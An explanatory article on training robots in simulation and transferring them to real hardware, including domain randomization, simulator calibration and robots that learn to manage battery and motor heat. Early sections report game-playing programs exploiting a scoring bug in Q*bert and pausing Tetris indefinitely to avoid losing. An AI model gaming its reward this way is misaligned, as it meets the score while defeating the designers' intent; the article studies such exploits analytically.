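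The closest case to simulated survival comes from the Atari game *Q\*bert*. A program from the University of Freiburg learned to jump off the platform so that an enemy would follow, killing them both. The program scored points for the enemy's death, and because of a bug, the game didn't count the program's death as a lost life. It could repeat the trick until the run reached its limit of 100,000 frames. Since dying didn't cut off its reward, the program had no incentive to avoid it.

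Lehman and colleagues chose these stories because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often such exploits happen. Most of the cases also involve evolution rather than reinforcement learning. But any search that optimises a score can find exploits, and the hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes were trained with reinforcement learning. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors, and that running it on a real robot may be dangerous.

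Searching on real hardware doesn't entirely remove the problem. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real, reconfigurable chip to tell two signals apart. The circuit worked, but it depended on the quirks of that particular chip and on the laboratory's temperature. The search had fitted the circuit to the conditions of the experiment, just as a search in simulation fits a policy to the simulator.

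### A program that paused Tetris

Tom Murphy's program for playing games on an old Nintendo console avoided losing without relying on an error in the simulator. Murphy described the method in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013). The paper appeared on 1 April in the proceedings of a humorous conference, but the program was real.

The program uses a recording of a person playing a game to find locations in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory whose values tend to rise, as a score or level number would. It treats further increases in those values as progress. It then plays the game in an emulator, a software copy of the console. At each point it tries about 40 short sequences of button presses, checks how the game might continue after each, and keeps the one that looks best.

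In *Tetris*, the player arranges falling blocks into complete lines to keep the pile from reaching the top. Murphy's program stacked the blocks badly and never completed a line, perhaps because the game gives a few points for each block that lands. Just before the next block would have ended the game, the program paused it and left it paused.

The program searched over button presses. It was not a reinforcement learner, since it had no policy and did not learn from losing. It could look ahead because the emulator let it return to an earlier moment and try something else, which a robot can't do in the real world.

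The same program also paused the video game *Bubble Bobble*. When its prospects looked bad, it waited for about a thousand frames until its random search found a better continuation, then unpaused and killed three monsters. Murphy thinks a paused game probably looked like modest progress, because some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, kept going up. The program could therefore pause simply because pausing scored better than the alternatives, without representing losing as something to avoid.

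Pausing a game to avoid losing should also work on a real console, because pausing is part of the game. It would not help a walking robot, because gravity keeps acting while the robot waits. A survival strategy that depends on a rule found only in the game can therefore fail to carry over, even when the simulator works exactly as its designer intended.

### What simulated survival leaves out

A typical simulator includes values for friction, delay and motor strength, which an engineer can correct by measuring the real robot. The designer may have left out other features of real survival entirely. Training with many different friction values may prepare a robot for a slippery floor, but it can't teach the robot to protect a part that its simulated body doesn't have.

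Simulators often leave out wear, so a simulated motor works as well on its millionth step as on its first. A heavy gait and a gentle one can then earn the same reward, even though the heavy one would ruin a real robot's gears much sooner, as the football robot's knees showed. Heat can also weaken motors and batteries. If the policy receives no temperature reading, the same action after the same observation may have different results in the morning and the afternoon.

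Simulated falls also do no lasting damage. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes training Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, in the real world, where a fall can quickly damage the hardware. The careful gait, which causes a fall on one step in a thousand, has a value of 91 out of 100. But if the controller acts 50 times a second, the robot falls every 20 seconds on average, or 180 times an hour, which would soon break a real robot. The value is still high because future rewards are discounted and the simulated body is always intact at the start of the next episode.

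A simulated world also has a fixed set of ways to die. Neither the hopper's world nor Yoshida's grid contains deep water, an open lift shaft or a person who unplugs the charger, and a policy can't learn from a hazard it never meets in training. The robot may still avoid such a hazard by luck. For example, a policy that has learned to stay off steep slopes may also turn away from a river bank.

Even the listed dangers may be harder to recognize on a real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators often use information that real sensors can't supply, such as the exact moment and place of a collision, to decide when to end an episode. Simulators also reset the world in ways that are impossible outside it, such as by placing objects in exact positions with preset speeds.

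Above all, a simulated agent can try again after it dies. Bao and colleagues estimate that a two-legged robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait, and early in training many of these end in a fall. If a fall destroys a real robot, its owners may still have a copy of the network, but they need another body to run it on. The reward formula doesn't include the cost of that body, so the only penalty for losing it during training is the reward lost from the rest of the episode.

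## How is the gap narrowed, and how much of it remains?

Engineers can make the simulator more accurate or train a policy that tolerates its errors. Most projects do some of both. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that an exact copy of the real world is unachievable but also unnecessary, because a policy that is robust to the differences between the two environments can succeed in both.

### Training in many worlds at once

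Domain randomization is a common way to make a policy robust. At the start of each episode, the program draws new values for friction, mass and other properties from ranges that the designer has chosen, and the policy has to cope with the resulting world. Training looks for the policy π with the highest

average of V(π, M) over the simulated worlds M,

where V(π, M) is the return that π earns in world M. For example, with two equally likely worlds, a policy that scores 100 in one and 20 in the other averages 60. It loses to a policy that scores 80 in both.

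Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a controller for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in simulation while varying the friction of its feet from 0.4 to 1.1 and the mass of each body part from 0.8 to 1.3 times its usual value. They also added noise to the sensor readings and gave the robot a random push every 10 to 15 seconds. The real robot took three kicks of increasing force and stumbled, but it never fell over completely.

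Randomization can make an agent more careful about falling without changing the reward. The careful gait from earlier, which earns 1 point per step and causes a fall on one step in a thousand, has a value of about 91.0. Suppose it is just as safe on a slippery floor. A faster gait earns 1.5 points per step and is equally safe on a floor with good grip, where its value is 136.5. On a slippery floor it causes a fall on one step in twenty, and its value drops to 25.2. An agent that trains only on the floor with good grip will learn the fast gait. If half of the training worlds are slippery, the fast gait's average value is 80.9, which is below 91.0, so the agent will learn the careful gait.

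If the real floor has good grip, this caution makes the robot lose a third of the value it could have had. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, warn that randomization can produce policies too conservative for agile movement.

A high average does not guarantee safety in every world. If fewer than about 41 per cent of the training worlds are slippery, the fast gait has the higher average, and the robot will keep falling on slippery floors. The designer's choice of training worlds therefore affects how cautious the agent becomes, as does the choice of discount factor.

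A policy with memory can partly avoid this trade-off. It can take a few steps, detect how much its feet slip, and switch to the gait that suits the floor. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) cites OpenAI's work on a robot hand as an example of training with memory. In 2018, OpenAI trained the hand in simulation to turn an object in its fingers, while varying friction and the object's appearance. In 2019, the hand manipulated a Rubik's cube after training in which the ranges of variation widened automatically as the policy improved. A separate program worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to learn how to turn them.

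### What the theory proves, and what it assumes

Chen and colleagues studied how much return a policy loses by training for the average world. They model the simulator as a set of M worlds, one of which behaves exactly like the real one, though nobody knows which. They define the gap as the best possible return in the real world minus the randomized policy's return there, over H steps without discounting. This differs from the performance gap, which compares the same policy's returns in simulation and reality.

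To begin the proof, suppose some policy loses at most C points in every world, compared with the best policy for that world. The policy that training finds has the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most C. A loss can't be negative, so if the losses in M worlds average at most C, none of them can be larger than M × C.

The rest of the proof constructs a policy with a small C. It uses memory to learn about the world it is in and adapts its behaviour. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, Chen and colleagues show that the loss of the randomized policy is then at most

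D × √(M³H),

where D limits how long, on average, the agent needs to get from any state to any other by the best route. Because of the square root, a run four times as long doubles the limit on the total loss but halves the limit on the loss per step. If the worlds are different enough for the agent to tell them apart, the total loss grows even more slowly, as a power of the logarithm of H. Without memory, the policy can't work out which world it is in, and the guarantee fails.

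The theorem assumes that training finds the policy with the best average performance across the simulated worlds, which real training rarely does. It also assumes that the real world is one of the simulated ones. When the designer draws friction from a continuous range, which gives infinitely many worlds, the theorem requires a reasonable share of them to be close to the real one.

The assumption that matters most for survival is that the agent can get from any state to any other. A robot that can stand up after a fall may satisfy it, but one that has broken a leg does not. Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption the loss can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate.

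For example, an agent might have to cross one of two bridges, one of which will collapse, when the two training worlds differ only in which one it is. The agent can find out only by crossing. Whatever policy it follows, in one of the two worlds it will choose the wrong bridge at least half the time and lose the reward for all the remaining steps. Memory doesn't help, because the agent doesn't survive to use what it has learned. Chen and colleagues call their assumption natural and give the example of moving a robot arm, but the assumption excludes irreversible mistakes, which an agent must avoid to survive.

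### Measuring the robot

A more accurate simulator reduces the need for randomization. In system identification, engineers record how the real robot moves and adjust the simulator's parameters until the simulated robot moves the same way. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) do this with the robot hanging in the air. They swing all its joints at once for 20 to 60 seconds, starting slowly and getting faster. Then 4,096 simulated copies, each with different parameter values, follow the same commands. An evolutionary algorithm searches for the values that give the smallest average squared difference between real and simulated joint positions.

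The search covers only four quantities per joint (inertia, damping, friction and a constant offset in the position reading) and one delay shared by all joints. That makes 49 numbers for a twelve-joint robot.

Recordings of movement can't determine every parameter. Leaving out friction and torque limits, a joint at position q with a target position q* obeys

Iq″ + dq′ = P(q* − q) − Dq′,

where q′ and q″ are its speed and acceleration, I is its inertia and d its damping. P and D are the controller's settings for stiffness and damping. If all four of these values double, the equation has exactly the same solutions. A simulator could therefore reproduce the recording perfectly with twice the real inertia. Bjelonic and colleagues avoid this by treating the controller's settings as known.

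After fitting the simulator, Bjelonic and colleagues trained policies without randomizing the robot's own dynamics. They still pushed the robot and varied the terrain and the ground friction, which a test in the air can't measure. The policies transferred to three main robots and ten others with no further training. ANYmal used 32 per cent less energy per metre travelled than with earlier methods. The researchers say the fitted simulator also let them use only four reward terms. Their results suggest that at least some robots can walk reliably without the extra caution that comes from randomizing their masses and motors.

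When a motor is too irregular for a few parameters to describe, engineers can train a neural network to imitate it. The network takes the recent positions and speeds of a joint and predicts the torque that the real motor will produce. The simulator then applies this torque instead of an idealized one. Hwangbo and colleagues used this technique in 2019 to transfer agile movements to the ANYmal robot. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz built such a network for the Go1 from recordings of its joints as it walked. They report great difficulty transferring policies before they added the network, but they don't say how those earlier policies performed.

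### Teachers with extra information

In a simulator, a policy can receive the exact friction of the floor and the force on each foot, which a real robot usually can't measure. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe a common two-phase method for using this information. Engineers first train a "teacher" policy by reinforcement learning and give it almost all the information in the simulator. They then train a "student" to imitate the teacher using only a recent history of joint angles and motion-sensor readings. This history gives indirect evidence of the hidden conditions, since a foot that keeps sliding after each step, for example, probably means the floor is slippery.

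A 2021 method called RMA, for rapid motor adaptation, applies the imitation at an earlier stage. The teacher compresses the hidden conditions into a short list of numbers, z, and chooses its action from z and the current sensor readings. A second network learns to estimate z from the recent history by minimising the squared difference between its estimate and the true z. On the real robot, this estimate changes as the robot moves between surfaces, so the gait changes too. The networks' parameters stay the same, so the robot can adjust only in ways it learned in simulation.

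Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* describes another option, which is to give the extra information only to the critic, since the robot doesn't need the critic after training. Gao and colleagues trained their humanoid this way.

### Correcting the simulator with real movements

Gao and colleagues also used recordings from the real robot to correct the simulator. They first trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation to copy movements from videos of people, including kicks and jumps. Early in training, the simulated robot often failed at jumps and learned to stay on the ground to avoid the penalties for a bad landing. To address this, the researchers at first ended an episode only when the robot was 1.5 metres away from the target movement, then gradually tightened the limit to 0.3 metres. This gave the robot time to learn to balance before it had to be accurate.

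Next, they ran the policies on the real G1 and recorded its state s and action a at each moment. When they put the simulated robot in the same state and applied the same action, it ended up in a slightly different position. A second network therefore learned a correction to the action, Δ, that brought the simulated result closer to the real one:

next simulated state = f(s, a + Δ(s, a)),

where f is the simulator's physics. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the network learns to reduce the commands to the legs, so the simulated robot can no longer make a jump that the real one can't. Gao and colleagues then fixed this network and trained the policy further in the corrected simulator. They removed the correction before running the policy on the real robot, whose motors already have the weaknesses that the correction imitates.

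For a kick, the correction reduced the average distance between parts of the robot's body and their target positions from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres. For a basketball celebration that involves balancing on one leg, the distance fell from 159 to 112 millimetres, although the recordings used for the correction didn't include this movement.

The simulated scores in *ASAP* cover other sets of movements, so they can't be used to work out how much of the gap remained. A test between two simulators gives a better estimate. For the most difficult movements, a policy trained and run in one simulator had an error of 116 millimetres. In a second simulator, which stood in for reality, the error was 175 millimetres without the correction and 129 with it, so the correction removed nearly four fifths of the increase. Gao and colleagues caution that the gap between a simulator and a real robot is larger than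 the gap between two simulators.

Collecting real data was also hard on the robots. The fast movements quickly overheated the motors, and two robots broke. A correction for all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recordings, so the team settled for correcting the four ankle joints, which are particularly hard to simulate because of their mechanical linkage. This took 100 recordings.

### Ten minutes in shoes

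Engineers can also let the policy keep learning on the real robot. *SHOES* (Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka, 2026) tested this on a four-legged Unitree Go2 wearing human shoes, which changed its grip, weight and foot shape. The original policy, with roughly 190,000 parameters, stayed fixed, while about 5,600 new trainable parameters could modify its behaviour within limits. These additions had no effect at first, so the robot began with its existing gait. It then learned over 30,000 time steps, or ten minutes of walking at 50 steps per second. To keep the robot from wandering off, a program repeatedly sent it to random points within a 3-by-2-metre area.

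On the real robot, the researchers measured speed at only one command, which was to walk backwards at 0.30 metres per second. The robot reached 0.15 metres per second barefoot, 0.10 with shoes, and 0.25 with shoes after the extra training. Even barefoot, it reached only half the commanded speed, which Tsuruhara and colleagues attribute to the sim-to-real gap. The extra training therefore seems to have corrected for some of that gap as well as for the shoes.

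The researchers tested more widely in simulation, at three speeds and in eight directions. On average, the shoes reduced the robot's speed to 67.0 per cent of its barefoot speed, and the extra training raised it to 93.5 per cent. These percentages can't be compared directly with the real test, which covered a single command, chosen because it had shown the largest loss in simulation.

The original reward included a penalty of 200 for episodes that ended in a fall, along with many smaller terms for posture and gait. When Tsuruhara and colleagues kept these terms during the extra training, the robot tended to stand still or walk timidly, so they rewarded only how well it followed commands. In simulated tests with four other kinds of footwear, including skates, the fall rate still dropped from 55.4 to 6.3 per cent. The robot had already learned to balance, and by this stage rewarding it for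 following commands was enough to keep it upright.

Training on the real robot caused no damage and needed no emergency stops. However, Tsuruhara and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't yet practical for footwear that makes the robot fall often, since an operator would have to pick it up each time.

### A humanoid that fetches bowls

The clearest side-by-side figures come from *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained a G1 humanoid entirely in simulation to walk up to a bowl, grasp it and lift it, using images from cameras on its head and wrist. The training used about 150,000 generated indoor scenes with randomized textures, lighting and camera positions. In each scene, a scripted program that knew the bowl's exact position demonstrated the task. These demonstrations provided roughly 650 hours of simulated experience and took about 40 hours to generate on a graphics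 processor.

The policy first learned to imitate these demonstrations. Its success rate in simulation rose from 40 per cent with 5,000 demonstrations to 67 per cent with 50,000, but did not improve further with 150,000. Rayyan and colleagues attribute this to the program having information that the policy lacked. The program worked through a fixed series of phases, such as reaching and closing the gripper, and tracked which phase it was in. The policy had no memory and had to infer the phase from the current images and joint positions. It often tried to grasp the bowl while still too far away. The same problem can arise whenever a policy learns from a teacher that acts on information the policy doesn't have.

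Reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 83 per cent. The policy attempted each task eight times from exactly the same starting state, with small random differences in its actions, so the method relies on the simulator's exact resets. Each attempt scored 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the algorithm compared that score with the average for the eight. If two of the eight succeeded, the average was 0.25, and the algorithm made the actions in those two attempts more likely and the actions in the other six less likely.

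The researchers then ran the policies on a real G1 in rooms that were new to it, without training them on real data. They also tested two variants of the imitation policy, one with a different vision network and one that gave joint targets as absolute positions instead of changes from the current position.

| Policy | Grasp only, simulated | Grasp only, real | Full task, simulated | Full task, real |
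|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 79.0% | 77.2% | 83.0% | 73.3% |
| Imitation only | 75.0% | 72.7% | 67.0% | 56.7% |
| Imitation, different vision network | 58.0% | 8.3% | 42.0% | 0% |
| Imitation, absolute joint targets | 62.0% | 16.7% | 45.0% | 0% |

Each simulated figure comes from 100 trials. The real figures come from 22 grasp trials and 30 full-task trials in the first two rows, and from 12 and 10 trials in the last two.

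The best policy's success rate on the full task was 9.7 percentage points lower on the real robot than in simulation. With only 30 real trials, the standard error of this difference is about 9 points, so the true gap could be zero or more than 20 points. The simulated score is also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the version of the policy that did best in the same simulated tests.

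The two variants seemed moderately successful in simulation but failed completely in a real room. This is very unlikely to be bad luck, because a policy with a real success rate of 45 per cent would fail ten times in a row only about once in 400 sets of trials. Simulated scores can rank policies in the right order, as they did here, and still be a poor guide to how well any of them will work on a real robot.

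The robot's balance was not part of this learning. The policy sends 15 commands ten times a second, including the body's speed and height, and a separate, already trained controller moves the legs. The leg controller doesn't learn from the point the policy earns for lifting the bowl. Rayyan and colleagues note that the robot therefore can't learn to brace itself against a heavy object or widen its stance to reach further.

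### Why walking transferred first

Rayyan and colleagues give two reasons why training in simulation became standard for walking before it did for handling objects. First, a robot that walks over ordinary ground touches the world mainly with its feet. Second, a walking policy can work from a few dozen readings of joint angles and body motion, whereas a policy that handles objects usually needs cameras, so training it requires simulated scenes with realistic and varied objects, which take a lot of work to build.

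The contacts are also harder to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simplified contact models can make a grasp unstable or cause an object to slip unexpectedly. A walking robot can often correct a bad step with the next one, but a cup that has rolled off the table is out of reach. *VLK* (2026), another project with the G1, used training data that contained mostly large objects, and its policy is better at carrying boxes with both hands than at grasping cups or tools.

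*FetchMan* complicates this explanation, because grasping transferred well. The best policy grasped bowls about as often on the real robot as in simulation, and the two variants failed because of how they processed images or expressed actions, not because contact physics differed. But bowls are easy to grasp. Rayyan and colleagues mention that MolmoBot, a similar system for robot arms, succeeded every time with bowls but only 66.8 per cent of the time with a wider range of objects. When they trained their own policy on many kinds of objects, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time in simulation and was noticeably less robust on the real robot than the policy for bowls.

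Walking also has to meet a lower standard than grasping in some tests. The Go2 that walked backwards at half the commanded speed would pass a test that only checked whether it stayed on its feet, while a gripper that closes a few centimetres short of the bowl has failed its task.

### Will simulation stay central?

Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, predicts that robot learning will follow the path of language models. Language models first learned to imitate text, then became more reliable through reinforcement learning because it scored the results of whole attempts. Robots that only imitate have similar reliability problems, and Vedder thinks correcting them by hand for every new task would be impractical. He is highly confident that the winning approach will be to build conventional simulations from real-world data, train robots in them by reinforcement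 learning, and transfer the results back to the real world.

USC's *From Generalists to Specialists* takes the opposite view for tasks that involve handling objects. It argues that simulations, videos of people and data from other robots rarely contain enough detail about a particular scene or the exact movements an unfamiliar task requires. It therefore recommends that robots specialise through reinforcement learning on real hardware, in the place where they will work. The essay *Stop Simulating, Start Experiencing* also argues for training robots in the real world.

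*FetchMan* supports Vedder's view. Its policy improved through a method that depends on repeating exactly the same situation, and it succeeded in most of its trials in unfamiliar rooms without any real data. When engineers change the robot's software, they can also replace simulated data more easily than real data, which they may have to collect again. In *SHOES*, however, ten minutes of real walking corrected errors that remained after simulation, and nobody had to build an accurate model of the shoes. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Vedder's approach also starts with real data, and the main disagreement is about where robots should do their trial and error.

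Training on real hardware exposes a robot to wear and heat, but the robot won't necessarily learn to protect itself from them. The policies in *ASAP*, for example, had no temperature reading and no reward for keeping the motors cool, so more practice on the real robot would have done little to teach them to rest before a motor failed.

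## Has survival behaviour itself been carried over to real machines?

Survival behaviour has carried over to real machines in a narrow form. Real robots have learned or evolved to capture batteries, return to a charging area and keep their motors from overheating. In each case, though, the designers singled out energy or temperature and built it into the training.

### Robots that forage for batteries

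The Cyber Rodent project in Japan had a broader aim, which its leader, Doya, describes as studying adaptive agents under "the constraints of self-preservation and self-reproduction". He calls these the defining features of life. Each Cyber Rodent is 22 centimetres long, with two wheels, a camera and a magnetic jaw that latches onto battery packs so that the robot can recharge. Building new robots would have been too hard for them, so they reproduce in software by sending each other "genes" (program parameters) over an infrared link.

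In one early experiment, a robot was rewarded for catching a battery pack and recharging. It started with random commands to its wheels and gradually learned to drive straight to the nearest pack. How well a robot learns this depends on settings such as how fast it updates its memory and how widely it explores. Doya's team evolved those settings in simulation, by copying and mutating the ones that led to the most captures, and then confirmed that they helped real robots learn. The real robots still had to learn to catch batteries themselves, but the simulation had given them a good way to learn.

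In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007) had evolution also shape the reward functions and the rule for choosing between behaviours. Because they had only a few robots, they had each one host a group of virtual agents that took turns controlling its body. They compared their method with standard evolution in simulation, then transferred the results to two real robots.

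In a later study of this scheme, *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, Elfwing and Doya (2014) simulated four robots in an arena with 4 to 16 batteries. A virtual agent lived for at most 288 seconds and died sooner if its energy ran out. When two agents mated, each one's chance of producing offspring depended on its energy level. Of an agent's 51 genes, 5 determined when it foraged and when it tried to mate, 42 set extra rewards that sped up learning, and 4 controlled the learning algorithm. Each agent learned to forage and mate from scratch, earning 1 point for each battery and 1 for each mating.

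After 1,000 generations, many agents were "foragers", which went for a battery even when they could see the back of a potential mate. Others were "trackers", which waited for the mate to turn round if they themselves had enough energy. Foragers had slightly more energy when they mated, at 81 per cent of the maximum compared with 77 per cent for trackers. But agents in a population of foragers averaged about 16 offspring each, compared with about 20 in a population of trackers.

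Elfwing and Doya ran this study entirely in simulation because running hundreds of generations on hardware would have been infeasible. They note that behaviours from their earlier work performed similarly on the real robots. That supports the transfer of foraging and mating, but the colony with its two strategies has existed only in software. Death also happened in software. When an agent ran out of energy, the program removed it from the group and another agent took over its body.

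### A robot that evolved to return to its charger

An older experiment avoided the gap between simulation and reality by running evolution on a physical robot. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada used a Khepera, the small wheeled robot that Jakobi and colleagues also worked with. They put it in a 40 by 45 centimetre box with a lamp over one corner, where a black patch on the floor marked the charging area. One hundred small neural networks controlled the robot one at a time, and the next generation was bred from the best of them.

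At each step, a network scored

V × (1 − i),

where V was the average speed of the wheels and i was the strongest reading from the sensors that detect nearby walls. It scored nothing while the robot was on the charging area. A full battery lasted 50 steps, and the researchers stopped every run after 150. A network that never recharged could therefore earn at most a third of the possible score, so returning to the charger was useful even though the score did not mention it.

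After 240 generations, which took ten days, the robot with the best network drove around the box until the battery was nearly empty, went straight to the charging area and left again as soon as it had recharged. It typically arrived with about 2 per cent of its energy left. This is a clear case of instrumental survival behaviour that evolved on a real machine. However, the battery was simulated in software, and the robot drew its power through a cable. With its real battery, which ran for 40 minutes and took 30 to recharge, the experiment would have lasted about six years.

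In *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, Floreano then tested what the network did when recharging failed. In one test, the robot reached the black patch as usual, but the program did not refill the battery. The robot moved around on the patch until its energy ran out. When he moved the lamp to another corner and left the charger where it was, the robot went to the lamp and searched there until its energy ran out.

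The second test is more informative because a working charger was still available. But a robot that normally reaches the charger with 2 per cent of its charge left has only enough energy for about one more step, so it could hardly have searched the other corners. Evolution had favoured robots that spent almost all their energy away from the charger, which worked only while the charger was in the expected place.

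Floreano next let evolution continue with the lamp in each new position. Within 20 generations, or about a day of running, the best networks performed as well as before. The population adapted without any individual network adapting, because networks that went to the wrong corner ran out of energy and descendants of others replaced them.

A robot can also stay charged without responding to its battery. Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003), in *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, evolved controllers for a simulated version of the task, with the charger in a new place each time. Some controllers chose among ready-made behaviours such as avoiding obstacles or stopping. The best type explored until the energy level was dangerously low, headed for the light and stayed until the battery was full. Most of the controllers that set the wheel speeds or basic movements directly stayed near the charging area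 and wandered into it at random. Both strategies kept the robot running, but only the first shows that the controller used its battery reading to decide when to recharge.

### Keeping a snowman's neck cool

Recent work on motor temperature uses the robots' real sensors and deals with a real danger to their hardware. One example is Disney's walking robot version of the snowman Olaf, which Müller, Knoop and colleagues, in *Olaf*, describe. Small motors in its slim, costumed neck have to hold up a heavy head, and they frequently overheated in early tests. Ordinary simulators don't calculate motor temperature, so the team added a formula for it:

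rate of warming = −0.038 × (T − 43.9) + 0.377 × τ²,

where T is the motor's temperature in degrees Celsius and τ is its torque in newton metres. The first term describes cooling and the second describes heat from the electric current. The researchers fitted the three numbers to 20 minutes of measurements from the robot. On ten minutes of new data, the formula was off by 1.87 degrees on average.

Setting the rate of warming to zero gives the temperature at which the motor settles. At a constant torque of 1.9 newton metres, that is about 80 degrees, the limit the team chose. At 2.4 newton metres, it would be just over 100 degrees. Because heating depends on the square of the torque, a modest reduction in torque lowers the temperature a lot.

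The policy receives the motor temperatures along with its other readings, and it loses points if a neck motor breaks the rule

rate of warming ≤ 0.312 × (80 − T).

At 70 degrees, the motor is allowed to warm by up to about 3 degrees per second. At 80 it is not allowed to warm, and above 80 it must cool. Temperature changes slowly compared with balance, so a penalty applied only above 80 degrees would often come long after the movements that caused the heat. Penalizing the rate of warming gives the policy feedback sooner, much as Keramati and Gutkin's reward for a drop in drive does.

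Müller and colleagues tested the real robot with a motion in which Olaf looks up and slowly turns his head. Without the temperature penalty, the neck motor's temperature reached 100 degrees within 40 seconds, and they stopped the test to prevent damage. With the penalty, the robot repeated the motion for an hour and the motor's temperature settled at about 77 degrees. As the motor approached its temperature limit, the policy moved the head to a more horizontal position, which took more torque at first but less afterwards. By the end, the joint angles were about 8 degrees from their targets on average.

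Olaf's reward also has a term named "Survival", but this is an alive bonus that has nothing to do with heat. The robot's protection against falls is mostly mechanical. A soft foam skirt absorbs some of the impact, and magnets let the arms and nose break away. The reward also penalises sudden changes in the vertical speed of the feet. The team added this penalty to make the footsteps quieter, and it lowered the average sound level by 13.5 decibels. They expect softer steps to make a robot last longer too, but they didn't test this.

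### Two quadrupeds that manage their own heat

A four-legged robot is harder to keep cool because its legs have to carry it at the same time. Qian and colleagues worked with the Unitree A1, which has twelve leg motors packed closely enough to heat one another. Their model treats each motor as a point that stores heat and exchanges it with its surroundings:

C × rate of warming = Q − (T − T_air)/R − Σ (T − T_j)/R_j.

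C is the heat needed to warm the motor by one degree, and Q is the heat the motor produces per second. The other two terms are the heat it loses to the air and to neighbouring parts, each at its own temperature T_j. Each R measures how strongly the air gap or metal between two parts resists heat flow.

The policy receives all twelve motor temperatures and loses points under the same kind of rule as Olaf's, with a limit of 60 degrees. A training episode lasts only 20 seconds, too short for a motor to heat up or cool down much. Qian and colleagues therefore started the simulated robots at many temperatures, some already above the limit, and added loads and steady pushes that made the motors work harder.

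The real A1 was tested on flat ground with a load of 3 kilograms and a commanded speed of 1 metre per second. With a policy trained without the heat penalty, it stopped after about 7 minutes, when its front left knee motor overheated. With the new policy, it walked for more than 26 minutes with every motor below the limit. In simulation, the new policy made the robot walk taller and take quicker steps. The taller stance supports more weight with the same joint torque, so the motors can work less hard.

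The walk ended because the battery was empty. The policy had no reading of the battery's charge and was not penalised for draining it, so it had learned to respond to only one of the two threats to its operation.

A policy that always walks in a way that saves its motors may perform worse when they are cool. Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, tried to avoid this by using two networks. They trained one to walk over slopes, stairs and rough ground with no information about temperature, and then froze it. The other receives the motor temperatures and adds a correction to each joint command:

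joint target = default position + walking command + heat correction.

The second network loses points for large corrections, which discourages it from changing the walking policy while the motors are cool. It also loses points when the motors warm up, and the weight of this penalty doubles roughly every two degrees above about 50 degrees. When Wan and colleagues instead trained a single network to handle both walking and heat on difficult terrain, it learned to stand still. They had to finish its training on nearly flat ground to get a usable comparison.

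Wan and colleagues tested all three controllers on a real A1 carrying a 3-kilogram load, along a 650-metre outdoor route with slopes, grass, cobblestones and stairs. The walking policy alone overheated a knee motor in about 5 minutes, before the robot was halfway. The single network kept the motors cooler, but the robot lost its balance going down stairs. With the heat correction, the robot finished in about 13 minutes, and its hottest motor stayed below 50 degrees. This run ended because the robot had completed the route, so its duration can't be compared directly with that of the policy that walked for 26 minutes. They don't report repeated outdoor runs, so it's hard to judge how reliable the improvement is.

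Wan and colleagues also started simulated robots with motors at 58 degrees, just below the limit. The motors overheated in about 70 per cent of these trials with the walking policy alone, and in less than 10 per cent with the heat correction added. But the corrected robots drifted off the commanded path in about 70 per cent of the trials on stairs. The researchers' explanation is that the policy turned the robots away from a climb that was heating their motors too quickly.

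The reward adequately explains why the robot leaves its assigned route, even though the behaviour looks like self-preservation. Near 60 degrees, the penalty for further warming can exceed the reward the robot loses by going the wrong way, and the designers chose both amounts. Some of the drift may also be a side effect of corrections that made steering worse, since the robot's turning speed fluctuated more when its motors were hot.

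### Learning from the battery

Battery use is hard to simulate because it depends on the motors, their control software and the rest of the electronics. Engineers usually penalize an estimate of it based on torque and joint speed. In *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion*, Nai, You and colleagues (2025) instead measured the current a real Unitree Go1 drew from its battery. They trained a network to predict this current from the motors' torques and speeds, then added the network to the simulator and penalized the predicted current.

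The policy therefore learned in simulation, but the measure of what it should save came from the real robot. The team repeated the cycle four times, each time testing the six most promising policies on the robot and using the new measurements to improve the predictions. They also penalized policies for differing too much from the one they had started with, because training could otherwise have found movements for which the network wrongly predicted a low current.

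Excluding the power the robot uses when its motors are idle, the final policy needed 24 to 28 per cent less power than the original. Total power use fell by about a fifth, enough for a battery to last roughly a quarter longer. The usual estimate led to savings of 5 to 12 per cent, with just as many policies tested on the robot. Policies that looked more efficient by that estimate often used more power in reality.

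This makes the robot more durable, but it isn't a response to danger. As with the marathon robot, the penalty for using power is the same at any level of charge. The Go1 learned a way of walking that uses less power, whereas Floreano and Mondada's Khepera changed its behaviour when its simulated battery was low.

### What crossed over

The cases differ in how much of the behaviour came from simulation, and in what the designers had settled beforehand.

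| Robot | Learned or evolved in simulation | Learned or evolved on the real robot | Fixed by the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Rodents | Foraging, mating, extra rewards, learning settings | Battery capture in some experiments | Points for batteries and matings; rules for death and reproduction |
| Khepera (Floreano and Mondada) | Nothing | The whole controller | Score for speed and avoiding walls; battery and floor sensors |
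| Olaf (Müller and colleagues) | Walking, standing, heat control | Nothing, but real data set the heat formula | 80-degree limit; heat penalty |
| A1 (Qian and colleagues; Wan and colleagues) | Walking, heat control | Nothing, but real data set the heat model | 60-degree limit; heat penalty |
| Go1 (Nai and colleagues) | Walking, power saving | A model of battery current | Penalty on current |

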